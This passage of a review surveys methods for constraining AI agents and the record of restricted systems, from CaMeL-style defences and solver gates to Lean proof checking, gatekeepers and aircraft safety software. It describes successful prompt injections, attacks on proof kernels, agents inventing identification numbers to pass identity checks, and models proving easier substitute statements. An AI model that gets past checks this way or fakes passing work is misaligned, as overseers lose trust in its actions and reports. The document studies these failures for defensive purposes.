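With its policies off, CaMeL's fixed plans still stopped all but 5 of 622 attacks. Garby and colleagues explain that many of these attacks were easy to stop because, in 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that no sensible plan for the task would contain. Only the other 47 pairs really test the labels. Because the repeated runs of a pair are not independent, a perfect record on 47 pairs supports a statistical guarantee of only about 92 percent resistance. That figure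 applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark, which is older than CaMeL and so includes no attacks designed to defeat it.

In two of the five successful attacks, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The planner wrote a program that would call whichever tool the file named, so even though the plan was fixed, it let the file's author choose which tool the agent called.

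Turning the policies on stopped every attack in the runs that finished, but it also cut the share of tasks completed from about two-thirds to 37.5 percent. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 tasks from all four parts of the benchmark, without any attacks. It completed 49. In 22 of the 48 failures, the plan did not do what the user wanted, and in most of the rest, a policy refused a legitimate action.

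Endorsement recovers much of this loss but makes the agent slightly less secure. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a fraudulent bill. Because the user had asked the agent to trust the file, no system of labels could have distinguished the fraudulent bill from a genuine one. Without endorsements, the agent refuses to pay from the file even when the bill is genuine.

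Other successors to CaMeL show a similar pattern. TypeGuard uses Haskell's type system to enforce policies on the code that an agent writes. Garby and colleagues report that it resisted all 105 attacks on AgentDojo's chat tasks, but that it completed only 8 of 21 tasks with its policies on, compared with 15 with them off. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TACIT, which uses Scala's types, stopped all but one of 1,926 attacks across the whole benchmark. In the exception, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the benchmark's scoring software counted as a successful attack. FIDES has a noninterference theorem, but only for one fixed form of agent loop. By design, FIDES also ignores secrets that leak through which branch a program takes.

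### Checking the whole plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so it may refuse the last step of a plan after the agent has carried out the others. This kind of check also can't enforce a rule that something must eventually happen. If a security team requires every incident ticket to be resolved or passed on, the agent can break the rule by finishing too early, even though no single action breaks it.

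CaMeLoT adds a check of the complete plan before the interpreter runs any of it. It converts the plan into a diagram of states, with one state for each step and a fork wherever the plan could branch. A model checker then examines every path through the diagram and tests it against rules about order and completion. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as a counterexample and can write a better plan. For the message to Bob, the counterexample is the path that ends in sending a message to an address from an untrusted source.

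The diagram lets every loop run any number of times, so the check covers every number of repetitions but sometimes rejects a safe plan. The check can't use facts known only during the run, such as who has access to a shared file. It could fully reproduce 22 of 28 AgentDojo policies on trusted data, and the interpreter still has to check the other six at each step.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent that responds to security alerts, and seven plans that each broke one of the rules. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose rules that CaMeL cannot express, so the result shows what CaMeLoT's check can do but not how often such rules matter.

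One rule requires human approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. The formal version requires only that the plan has called the approval tool. If a manager refuses and the tool only reports the refusal, a plan that disconnects the computer anyway still satisfies the formal rule. The guarantee holds for the formal rule, but it prevents unapproved disconnections only if the approval tool halts the plan until someone approves.

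### Typed actions in business software

Many companies want an agent that can create a client, send an invoice or change a phone number in software they already use, and don't need one that writes programs. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes a layer that lets a model request such actions without giving it access to the database. Developers define each action in a typed contract, which lists the required inputs, the permission the user needs and the function that makes the change. The model sees only the actions that the current user may perform. The layer checks the inputs of each request and holds sensitive requests until a person confirms them. It then passes requests to the same functions that the software's ordinary screens use.

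They tested the layer in April 2026 on 25 tasks in a customer-records system, with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The agent completed 23 tasks and made no unsafe changes. With three of the safety checks turned off, it completed 17 and changed the wrong record twice. In one test, the user asked it to update John's phone number when there were three clients called John. The full system listed all three and let the user choose. The system without the three checks picked the wrong one and reported success.

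The wrong John is a valid client in the right part of the database, and the user has permission to edit him, so types and permissions don't catch this mistake. The protection came from a search for multiple matching names, which was less reliable than the other checks. The system asked for clarification in 3 of 4 ambiguous cases with the checks on, and in 1 of 4 with them off. Sohail and Haider distinguish this protection from limits that the code enforces whatever the model does. If the layer removes "create client" from the list of actions, the model cannot create a client, so the three tests of that limit could only confirm that the code works.

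The study is too small to support a strong claim about safety. Each task ran once in each condition, and with no unsafe change in 25 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 11 percent at 95 percent confidence. The study also compares the system with a weakened copy of itself. People stepped in on 8 of the 25 tasks when the checks were on and on none when the checks were off, so some of the improvement came from human help. Every multi-step task failed without the confirmation step, apparently because the software sent all the actions in quick succession. A better-built system without that step might not have this problem.

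When the full system rejected a form, it listed the missing fields, and the model asked the user for them. With the checks off, the model received only a general error message and guessed. This result is likely to hold more widely. A restriction can help a weak model finish its work when the system gives the reason for a rejection.

### Proof-constrained actions

Actions that are each permitted can add up to a forbidden result. Suppose an agent may transfer up to 500 dollars a day and requests three transfers of 200. A gate that checks each transfer separately allows all three. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (May 2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues propose a gate that keeps a running total. The agent has to submit each action in a fixed format, which ordinary code translates into a logical formula. A solver tests whether the formula is consistent with the current state and with rules that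 the agent can't edit. After two transfers the total is 400. The third would bring it to 600, which contradicts the rule that the total never exceeds 500, so the gate blocks that transfer.

They prove by induction that every state the agent can reach obeys the rules, much like the argument for a shield around a machine. The starting state obeys the rules, a blocked action leaves the state unchanged, and a permitted action leads to another state that obeys them. The theorem holds for any number of steps and any model, however capable or hostile.

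The theorem assumes that every action passes through the gate, that the agent cannot tamper with the rules or the recorded state, and that each action has exactly the effect in the world that its formula describes. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. The formula must also determine every fact that the rules mention. The solver approves an action if the formula, the state and the rules can all be true together, so if a fact is missing, the solver can assign it any value that makes the action acceptable. In the transfer example nothing is missing, because the old total and the amount determine the new total.

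Wu and colleagues tested the gate on legitimate transfers and on attempts to split a large transfer or change the daily limit. The gate made no mistakes with any of the five language models used as the agent. A language model that judged the same requests was right between 43 and 100 percent of the time. Gates that examined each action separately were right half the time for four of the five agents. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average, compared with about 15 seconds for the judge. Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations of the mechanism, and the tests are too narrow to show how well the gate would work with the mix of tools an ordinary company uses.

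Wu and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. The gate proves only that an action obeys the rules people wrote, so an agent can exploit any danger they overlooked. Someone has to write the rules and the translation by hand, which becomes impractical as the number of possible actions grows. Agents may also be able to evade fixed formats in complex settings, and using a second language model to interpret the agent's intentions would bring back the uncertainty that the gate was meant to remove. Wu and colleagues conclude that their method suits a short list of rights that must never be violated better than broad business rules.

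### Turning language into formal rules

People usually state what they want from an agent in ordinary language, so a person or program has to translate it into a formal language before a solver can use it. Dantas and colleagues call this translation the bottleneck of the field. On a benchmark where models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language, 96.1 percent of GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid but only 24.8 percent had the right meaning. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2 percent. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and today's models are far more capable, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a current model would go wrong. But whichever model does the translation, a verifier that receives the wrong rule can correctly report that an unsafe plan obeys it.

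One response is to have the model translate smaller pieces. In *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a model breaks a request into simple facts, looks each one up in the record of what the agent did, and passes the results to a solver. In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most 800 dollars, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends 750 dollars, but its flight lands on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on 15 March. The solver accepts the price and rejects the dates. Across three benchmarks, this method was on average 16.6 percent more accurate than having a model judge the whole record. But a majority vote of three language models determined which answers counted as correct, and one of the three was also the judge in these tests, so the figure measures agreement with that vote. The proof covers only how the facts combine,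 so if the model misreads the arrival date, the solver will prove the wrong conclusion.

Dantas and colleagues also conclude that the guarantees available for agents cover only single steps or short stretches. The verified systems in their review handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas a long programming task may take hundreds. Static checks cover longer workflows, but only those that someone has diagrammed in advance. One such check, AgentProof, analyses diagrams with up to 5,000 steps in under a second. When it was applied to 18 existing workflows, 55 percent failed a rule about human approval. The theorems of Wu and colleagues and of Garby and colleagues do hold for runs of any length. They cover only rules that the software can enforce one step at a time, such as keeping a running total below a limit, and no comparable method guarantees that a long task ends well.

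The review rates the certainty of its evidence as very low for seven of its nine main claims, mostly because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow setting. One person did the original screening, and a repeat search in September 2026 found ten relevant earlier studies that the review had missed.

### Blocked steps and unfinished tasks

The claim that Dantas and colleagues consider most important is that blocking unsafe steps often fails to produce a safely finished task. It is among the claims with very low certainty. It comes from *The Verifier Tax* by Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), who ran two small open models as customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop in 2,970 conversations. The agents had to follow rules such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an order. In the strictest arrangement, a checker given these rules reviewed every action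 and sent back the ones it rejected.

The checker caught up to 94 percent of the violations. The study gives this figure both as a share of actions and as a share of conversations, which are different measures. Yet in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of the tasks correctly without breaking a rule. After a rejection, they completed the task at most 21 percent of the time, and almost never in the shop. The planning and checking also made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. Many violations occurred because the agent invented a customer's identification number to get past the identity check.

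The study is weaker evidence against hard limits than the review suggests. The checker was the same small language model as the agent, with different instructions. If it rejected three attempts in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway so that the conversation could continue. The checker was therefore closer to a soft limit on an infusion pump, which a nurse can override, than to a hard limit. The study does show that a weak agent rarely recovers after a refusal. Agent-C avoided this problem by steering the model to a permitted action, and Sohail and Haider's system reduced it by telling the model what to fix.

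Invented identification numbers are a problem for most of the other designs too. Dantas and colleagues compared seven systems for checking or restricting agents and found that none fully tests whether an identifier is genuine. A grammar accepts any number in the right format. CaMeLoT trusts values the planner writes into its own plan, because its labels are meant to stop attacks by outsiders, so a number the planner made up would pass. A gate would have to compare the number with the one the customer gave or the database returned, which takes a few lines of ordinary code.

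## Systems whose outputs must pass a mechanical proof check

A gate can require the system that proposes an action to supply a proof that the action meets the specification. The gate then only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. For example, someone looking for the factors of 8,051 may try 22 smaller primes before reaching 83, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are factors, however they were found. In the same way, a small program that people have read can check a proof found by a huge neural network that nobody understands.

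The checker only checks the steps of the proof it receives, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of check. It rejects the program if a step fails or the proof is missing, which means it also rejects safe programs that nobody has proved safe.

### What a proof kernel does

Lean is a language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements, programs and proofs. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), Freer and Subramanian describe the language's core as a small trusted kernel that checks proofs from untrusted sources.

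In Lean, a statement is a type, much as "whole number" is a type in ordinary programming, and a proof is an expression of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function *f* that turns any proof *a* of A into a proof *f*(*a*) of B. The kernel works out the type of each part of the expression. If someone applies *f* to a proof of C instead, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the proof. The kernel also simplifies expressions, tests whether two of them are equal by definition, and checks the definitions of new types, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains. The tools that search for proofs are separate from the kernel, so an ordinary mistake in one of them can't make an invalid proof pass.

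Proof checking is fast even for large libraries. Lean's shared mathematics library, mathlib, had more than two million lines by 2025 (Leo Yao, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, 2026). One independently written kernel checks the whole library in 37 minutes (Lean, *Checker "kiota"*).

A successful check still depends on several assumptions. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, lists them and classes any AI-written proof that no person has reviewed as possibly malicious. Lean displays blue ticks beside a proved theorem even if the proof relies on an earlier, unfinished theorem. A command that lists the proof's axioms exposes this. But a submitted file can also run code while Lean processes it, which might change how Lean interprets the theorem's statement.

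Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking untrusted proofs. A person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, confirms that it proves exactly that statement from permitted axioms, and on its strictest setting checks it with several kernels. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, comparator, the sandbox and the wording of the statement, and to assume that no bug or combination of bugs makes all the kernels accept an invalid proof.

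That last assumption failed in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you keep halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the official kernel failed to check one part of an unusual type definition. In that part, the false proof contained an expression that nanoda, the main independent kernel, accepted because of an unrelated bug. That bug had been fixed a week earlier, so only an outdated copy of nanoda accepted the proof.

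Lean's creator, de Moura, and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after receiving the kernel bug report. According to their release notice, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug made it possible to prove any statement, even under comparator. Six days earlier they had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparator would have caught attempts to exploit that one, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

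The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Carneiro found one in Lean while proving parts of a second checker, Lean4Lean, correct. AI systems can now help find these bugs, so anyone who uses a checker to constrain a capable AI system has to expect attacks on the checker itself. Lean now comes with five kernels, which makes a false proof harder to construct but not impossible. The kernels' independence matters more than their number. For example, Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design.

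### The gatekeeper

The Guaranteed Safe AI framework of Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues applies the same division of labour to actions in the world. It combines a world model, a specification, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof certificate. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) turned the framework into a design, called a gatekeeper, for a research programme at ARIA, a British funding agency. ARIA has since changed the programme's direction.

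In that design, AI systems help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and teams of people audit it. The specification is typically an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome. Other AI systems search for a proof that the proposed controller keeps the probability within this limit, and a formally verified proof checker checks the proof.

Suppose an AI system schedules a battery on a power line that can carry 100 megawatts (MW). The world model predicts that all other demand on the line in the next hour will be between 58 and 82 MW. If the AI system asks to charge the battery at 15 MW, the certificate is one line of arithmetic: 82 + 15 = 97, which is below 100. A request for 20 MW could bring the total to 102, so no valid certificate exists and the battery stays idle. The AI system may have had good reason to expect low demand, but the gatekeeper accepts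 only proofs based on the audited model.

The guarantee depends on demand staying within the range, and the risks from small gaps in a world model add up over time. If demand has at most a 0.1 percent chance of leaving the range each hour, the certificates limit the probability of an overload to 2.4 percent a day. A real grid model would have thousands of variables, and its certificates would take far more computation.

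The battery's gatekeeper is an action restriction. Dalrymple's design also includes a model restriction, which involves retraining the AI system into a neural network that is easier to verify, then proving how that network will behave before deployment. This avoids a check at every step, but verifying neural networks is difficult.

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of AI systems more capable than people. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible, and that cheap, reliable hardware can check proofs. Their proposal relies on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Such code comes with a proof that running it will meet a specification. Graphics processors, drones and DNA synthesizers would contain secure hardware that keeps them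 from operating without a valid proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro want the proof requirement to cover all sufficiently powerful hardware worldwide, which would restrict much more than a gatekeeper for one application would. They expect that most programs running on this hardware would not be neural networks, because they consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI tools would turn these into ordinary code with proofs.

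Part of the claim is true by definition, since only a proof can give a guarantee of this kind. It is still unclear whether anyone can state the harms people fear precisely enough to prove theorems about them. The July bugs also reveal a gap in the reasoning. A system can't prove a falsehood in a sound logic, but it may find a way to make a faulty checker accept one.

### What passed the check in 2026

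Tegmark and Omohundro divided the production of proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering a method, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two the hard ones, and both have since become much easier for AI systems.

The most striking results are in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the proof had been formalized in Lean a day later.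 In December, Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. A formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) in Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

The models that produced these proofs could try any argument and write any text while they searched. The check restricted only what counted as a proof, so the models themselves were not constrained systems. Passing the check also doesn't show what else an agent did along the way, such as running other programs. This may not matter for a theorem, because only the proof is needed.

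Software is further behind, but not by much on small problems. Leo Yao gave models 423 specifications and asked for Lean code with a proof that the code met them. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0 percent when it could search mathlib, see error messages and be called up to 50 times. Stronger models have appeared since this test in spring 2026. Yao concludes that the field needs harder tests based on modern code, and notes that formal verification remains rare in production software. The test supplied the specifications, which developers would have to write themselves in an ordinary software project.

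*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes an attempt to build a whole system. Over five weeks in July and August, Hickey used consumer subscriptions to direct five long-running Claude agents. They produced a compiler, a design for a small processor, a program that runs several tasks at once, and more than 320,000 lines of checked mathematics. The mathematics includes Chen's theorem, that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. Hickey reviewed statements and designs but no proofs. Over almost five days that Hickey measured in detail, the agents added 56,951 lines of Lean, and Hickey was present for about 37 hours.

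The processor relied partly on checks weaker than proof. The design first submitted for manufacture had 902 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. Software had generated 288 of them, or 32 percent, from designs that Lean's kernel had checked. The rest came from hardware code that the agents wrote directly. Tools other than the kernel checked that the final circuit matched the hardware code.

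Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record. A working kernel ensures this, so it is little evidence of how well the agents performed. Lean's developers fixed the two kernel bugs during these same weeks, but exploiting them takes deliberate trickery. The log of other errors is better evidence about the agents. In two weeks of the mathematical work, the kernel and the agents' checks on one another caught more than 250 design errors, including outdated citations and claims that went beyond the measurements.

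Hickey also concludes that, at the speed of AI, proof checking is essential to productivity rather than overhead. The study can't establish this because it has no comparison with similar work done without proofs. The project did measure the overhead of verification relative to unverified work, but withdrew the figure the same day, after another run changed it by a factor of 52. In one of the three runs, the overhead fell within the traditional range of 10 to 100 times. Hickey spent fifteen years building proof systems and doesn't claim that others would get the same results. The study does show that one expert can now attempt work that used to take a team years.

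### Proving the wrong thing

A kernel can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what its author wanted. Even a task as simple as sorting can be specified wrongly. Suppose the input is the list 3, 1, 3 and the first attempt at a specification requires only that each item in the output be no larger than the next. An empty list has no items out of order, so a program that deletes every item meets this specification. The table shows the effect of adding requirements.

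| Requirements so far | An output that satisfies them |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It is also as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains the same values as the input | 1, 1, 3 |
| It also contains each value as many times as the input does | 1, 3, 3 |

For a list of numbers, the last version allows only one output, but it doesn't limit the running time. A program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one meets the specification, but 20 different items have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and trying them all would take 77 years at a billion a second. And if a hospital sorts patients by urgency, the specification doesn't determine which of two equally urgent patients goes first. An experienced programmer would think of these points because people have been sorting lists by computer for decades, but there is no such experience with new tasks.

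One way to find gaps in a specification is to try to prove its obvious consequences. For example, sorting three items should give three items, but an attempt to prove this from the first version fails. In a related method, Hickey has the agents write a simpler restatement of each result, and the kernel checks that it follows from the full specification. A person who reads only the restatement can therefore underestimate what the proof established but can't overestimate it. Hickey also has the agents look for omissions and contradictions in the written requirements before work begins, and forbids them to weaken a statement to make it easier to prove.

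That rule guards against a problem described in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026), which warns that language models sometimes replace a problem with an easier one and prove that instead. Comparator catches the substitution if a person wrote the original statement in Lean. If the model writes both the statement and the proof, a person has to check that the statement matches what they meant. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want people to keep writing the specifications, with AI assistance.

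Specifications become much harder to write when they concern effects on other systems. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepts that a C program could carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, or that attackers can't overflow its memory. But to prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in a database server on the internet, even through a series of innocent-looking requests, the checker would need a model of every server the program might contact, including bugs nobody has found yet.

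A designer can replace this requirement with a stricter one that is easier to check, for example that the program contacts only two named servers and sends them only three kinds of request. This is provable and prevents most of the possible damage, although one of those requests might still trigger a bug. However, the program then can't do anything that needs a third server.

Young uses information theory to argue in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of an ambiguous idea such as "harm" must be incomplete. If so, no list of rules can cover all harms. This limit doesn't affect proofs about particular harms. For example, a proof that a battery never overloads a power line doesn't depend on a general definition of harm.

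### Can anyone model the physical and social world?

The best-known critique of these proposals is Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds also objects to papers that claim too much for formal verification. Both value it as an engineering tool. The dispute is about whether proofs can give strong guarantees against the most serious dangers from AI.

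Dickson starts from the premise that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the software was free of certain internal faults. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80 percent. Dickson adds that engineers can estimate, but not guarantee, how often a bridge or a drone will fail.

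Omohundro replied in the comments that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on them. Other commenters were not convinced, and one pointed out that nobody can predict in detail how water freezes under pressure from fundamental physics alone. Engineers use approximations tested in particular settings, and overbuild their designs to allow for what the approximations miss.

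Overbuilding also works for proofs, because a conservative world model only has to include what will happen among the possibilities, not predict it. If the battery's owner isn't sure that other demand will stay between 58 and 82 MW, the model can allow anything from 50 to 90 MW. The highest charging rate that the gatekeeper can approve then falls from 18 MW to 10 MW, so the request for 15 MW fails. The guarantee now covers more possibilities, but the battery charges more slowly. This answers Dickson only where people can put a rough limit on the model's error, as they can for power lines and brakes.

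Dickson argues that the most serious dangers are of that second kind, and gives the example of a DNA synthesizer that provably never makes anything harmful. Predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex.

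A critic of the essay objected that the actual proposal was only for a synthesizer that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. That is feasible because a machine can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, without simulating a body. But it leaves out pathogens that aren't on the list, including new ones that an AI system might design. Tegmark and Omohundro's paper also describes AI systems that would refuse to produce biochemical designs unless these were provably safe for humans, and Dickson's objection to that broader claim still holds.

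Misinformation is harder still. A chatbot's developer can't know whether the user will post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so it isn't clear whose mind the model would have to include. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context. In his reply, Omohundro concentrates on infrastructure, such as software without security holes and cryptography without weaknesses, where people can state the requirements precisely, and he offers no proof about misinformation. When a commenter objected that a hostile AI system could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, Omohundro agreed that the problem was potentially huge.

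Dickson also doubts that anyone could gather enough data to start such simulations. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. For simpler systems, runtime checks reduce the need for data. The battery's gatekeeper doesn't need data on every household, because a meter on the line measures their total demand. If demand rises above 82 MW, the assumption behind the certificate has failed, and a fallback controller can stop the charging. Dickson expects such checks to make vehicles and drones safer without proving that they never crash.

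A runtime check helps only if the warning comes in time to act. The battery can stop charging within seconds, well before the line overheats. Nobody can recall a released virus or a published secret, so for those dangers the proof has to hold before the system acts.

Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI systems would bring major help with all this only once they far surpassed people, which would be too late. The proofs of 2026 don't refute that prediction, though they came sooner than it might suggest. Dickson conceded that AI would probably get better at finding proofs, and located the difficulty in models and specifications. Mathematicians had agreed on a precise statement of the Navier–Stokes problem long before 2026. No comparable statement exists for the effects of a new virus or a misleading message, and the results in mathematics and software don't show that AI systems can supply one.

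Dickson's last point is that even if a synthesizer comes with a valid proof, its buyer can't easily tell whether the circuits inside match the ones in the proof, or whether someone has added a backdoor. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't check which model is answering. Tegmark and Omohundro would rely on secure hardware that runs only proven code, but someone must then establish that the hardware matches its design. For Hickey's processor, a small team's checks run from the specification to the final list of logic gates, but people will still have to test the physical chip, due in May 2027, like any other.

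## What restricted systems have done in service

A few restricted systems have been used for years in aircraft, on city streets and in laboratories. Their records include failures that a proof or simulation might miss, but cover only the conditions in which the systems operated.

### Pulling up before the ground

A distracted or unconscious fighter pilot can fly a working aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to such crashes. To prevent them, the laboratory's Auto GCAS software takes over the controls at the last moment and pulls the aircraft up.

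The software repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It does nothing while the path clears the ground by a set margin. When the path is about to breach that margin, the software flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot. This is an action restriction that works much like the Simplex design, with the pilot as the untrusted controller.

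Suppose the aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s, needs one second to roll upright, and then pulls up at four times the acceleration of gravity. It loses 125 metres during the roll and about 215 metres during the pull-up, so the recovery must start at least 340 metres above the ground. In a 60-degree dive, the same recovery takes just over 1,000 metres. An alarm set at a fixed height of 1,000 metres would interrupt every low-level training flight, and pilots would soon want to switch it off. A system that calculates the recovery path avoids most of these interruptions, because an aircraft flying level at 100 metres over flat ground can still escape easily.

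The laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. The saves are good evidence that the system works, since a dive with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have ended in a crash. But they don't provide a statistical guarantee, because the tally doesn't include the hours flown, the needless pull-ups or any crashes that the system failed to prevent. The system also depends on its map, which may not include a new mast. The pilot can also override the system, as Defence Blog points out, so it is not a hard limit for a pilot who is awake but mistaken.

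### A lookup table in the cockpit

ACAS X is a family of systems that advise pilots or unmanned aircraft how to avoid a mid-air collision. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes a move from the older TCAS II to one member of the family, ACAS Xa. Another member, ACAS Xu, is for unmanned aircraft, and Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check neural versions of it.

The approved form of ACAS X contains no neural network. Its designers calculate a large table in advance, using a probabilistic model of how encounters develop. An engineer on the project explained to the Flight Safety Foundation that, in flight, the software looks up the penalty for each possible action in the current situation and chooses the action with the lowest. In one example, not alerting the pilot had a penalty of 0.8 and telling the pilot to level off had one of 0.1, so the system advised levelling off. It repeats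 the calculation every second.

Industry committees write the performance standards that equipment must meet before regulators approve it. The standard for ACAS Xa is DO-385, and the one for ACAS Xu is DO-386. Committee minutes from RTCA (2021), the US body that publishes these standards, list the approval of DO-386 on the agenda for September 2020.

The much smaller networks that researchers trained to replace the ACAS Xu table did slightly better than it in simulated encounters. However, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* that such a network cannot be certified for aircraft unless someone verifies it exhaustively. An engineer can check a stored table by comparing every entry with the reference version, but a network that matches the table at every entry could still give bad advice at some point between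 entries.

Comparing the entries shows that the aircraft carries the right table, but not that the table's advice prevents collisions. Whether it does depends on how well the model of encounters matches real traffic, including pilots who respond late or not at all. It will take a long time to find out from service experience, because mid-air collisions are so rare that even a somewhat worse system would probably go years without one.

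### A helicopter that hostile testers could not take over

The US military's research agency, DARPA, used proofs to protect vehicles from hackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). One vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. According to DARPA, a red team of hired attackers could take over the programme's systems remotely at the start.

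In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher describes a vehicle's mission computer that ran seL4, a small operating-system core with a formal proof of correctness. seL4 divided the computer into two partitions, one for the security-critical code, including the links to the ground station and the flight-control computer, and one for ordinary Linux with the camera software. The researchers did not try to verify all the software, but they proved that attackers could not exploit certain memory errors, that malformed or unauthenticated messages could do no harm, and that the vehicle would act on authenticated ones.

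The red team had the design documents and source code, and was allowed to install its own code in the camera's partition of the computer. According to the engineer Darren Cofer, the team might still have interrupted the camera, but it could not reach the flight controls or the component that authenticates messages (*Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, Aviation Today, 2017).

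At the end of the programme, the red team attacked the Little Bird helicopter in flight with two test pilots on board, and the attack failed. The pilots could not tell the verified version from the original when flying it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 flight in which the helicopter followed its whole course autonomously and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

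These results are strong because the proofs cover every message within their assumptions, and the attacks tested whether those assumptions held on a real aircraft. DARPA says nobody has successfully hacked the system since, but this is weaker evidence because few attackers ever get near a research helicopter. The proofs don't cover the camera's accuracy. The Little Bird can use its camera to locate a point on the ground and then circle it, and a partition cannot correct a wrong location.

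The partitions used in HACMS can also hold a learned model, though the HACMS software wasn't one. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran existing, unmodified software for coordinating several drones inside a virtual machine on seL4, which controlled all the software's inputs and outputs. So far, the company has demonstrated this in a simulated surveillance mission that used real hardware.

### Driverless taxis

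Nobody has proved that a car will drive safely through a city. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the US, relies instead on a task restriction and a large amount of evidence. Its cars run without a driver only in areas the company has chosen and mapped, so they can be compared with people who drive in the same places.

The newest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles in five areas through June 2026.

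The table gives the number of crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance, calculated from the published reductions. The last column is a 95 percent confidence range calculated from the number of crashes, as if the human rate were known exactly.

| Crashes | Source | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable to police | IIHS | 200 | 64 | 68% | 59–75% |
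| Any injury | Waymo | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any airbag deployed | Waymo | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

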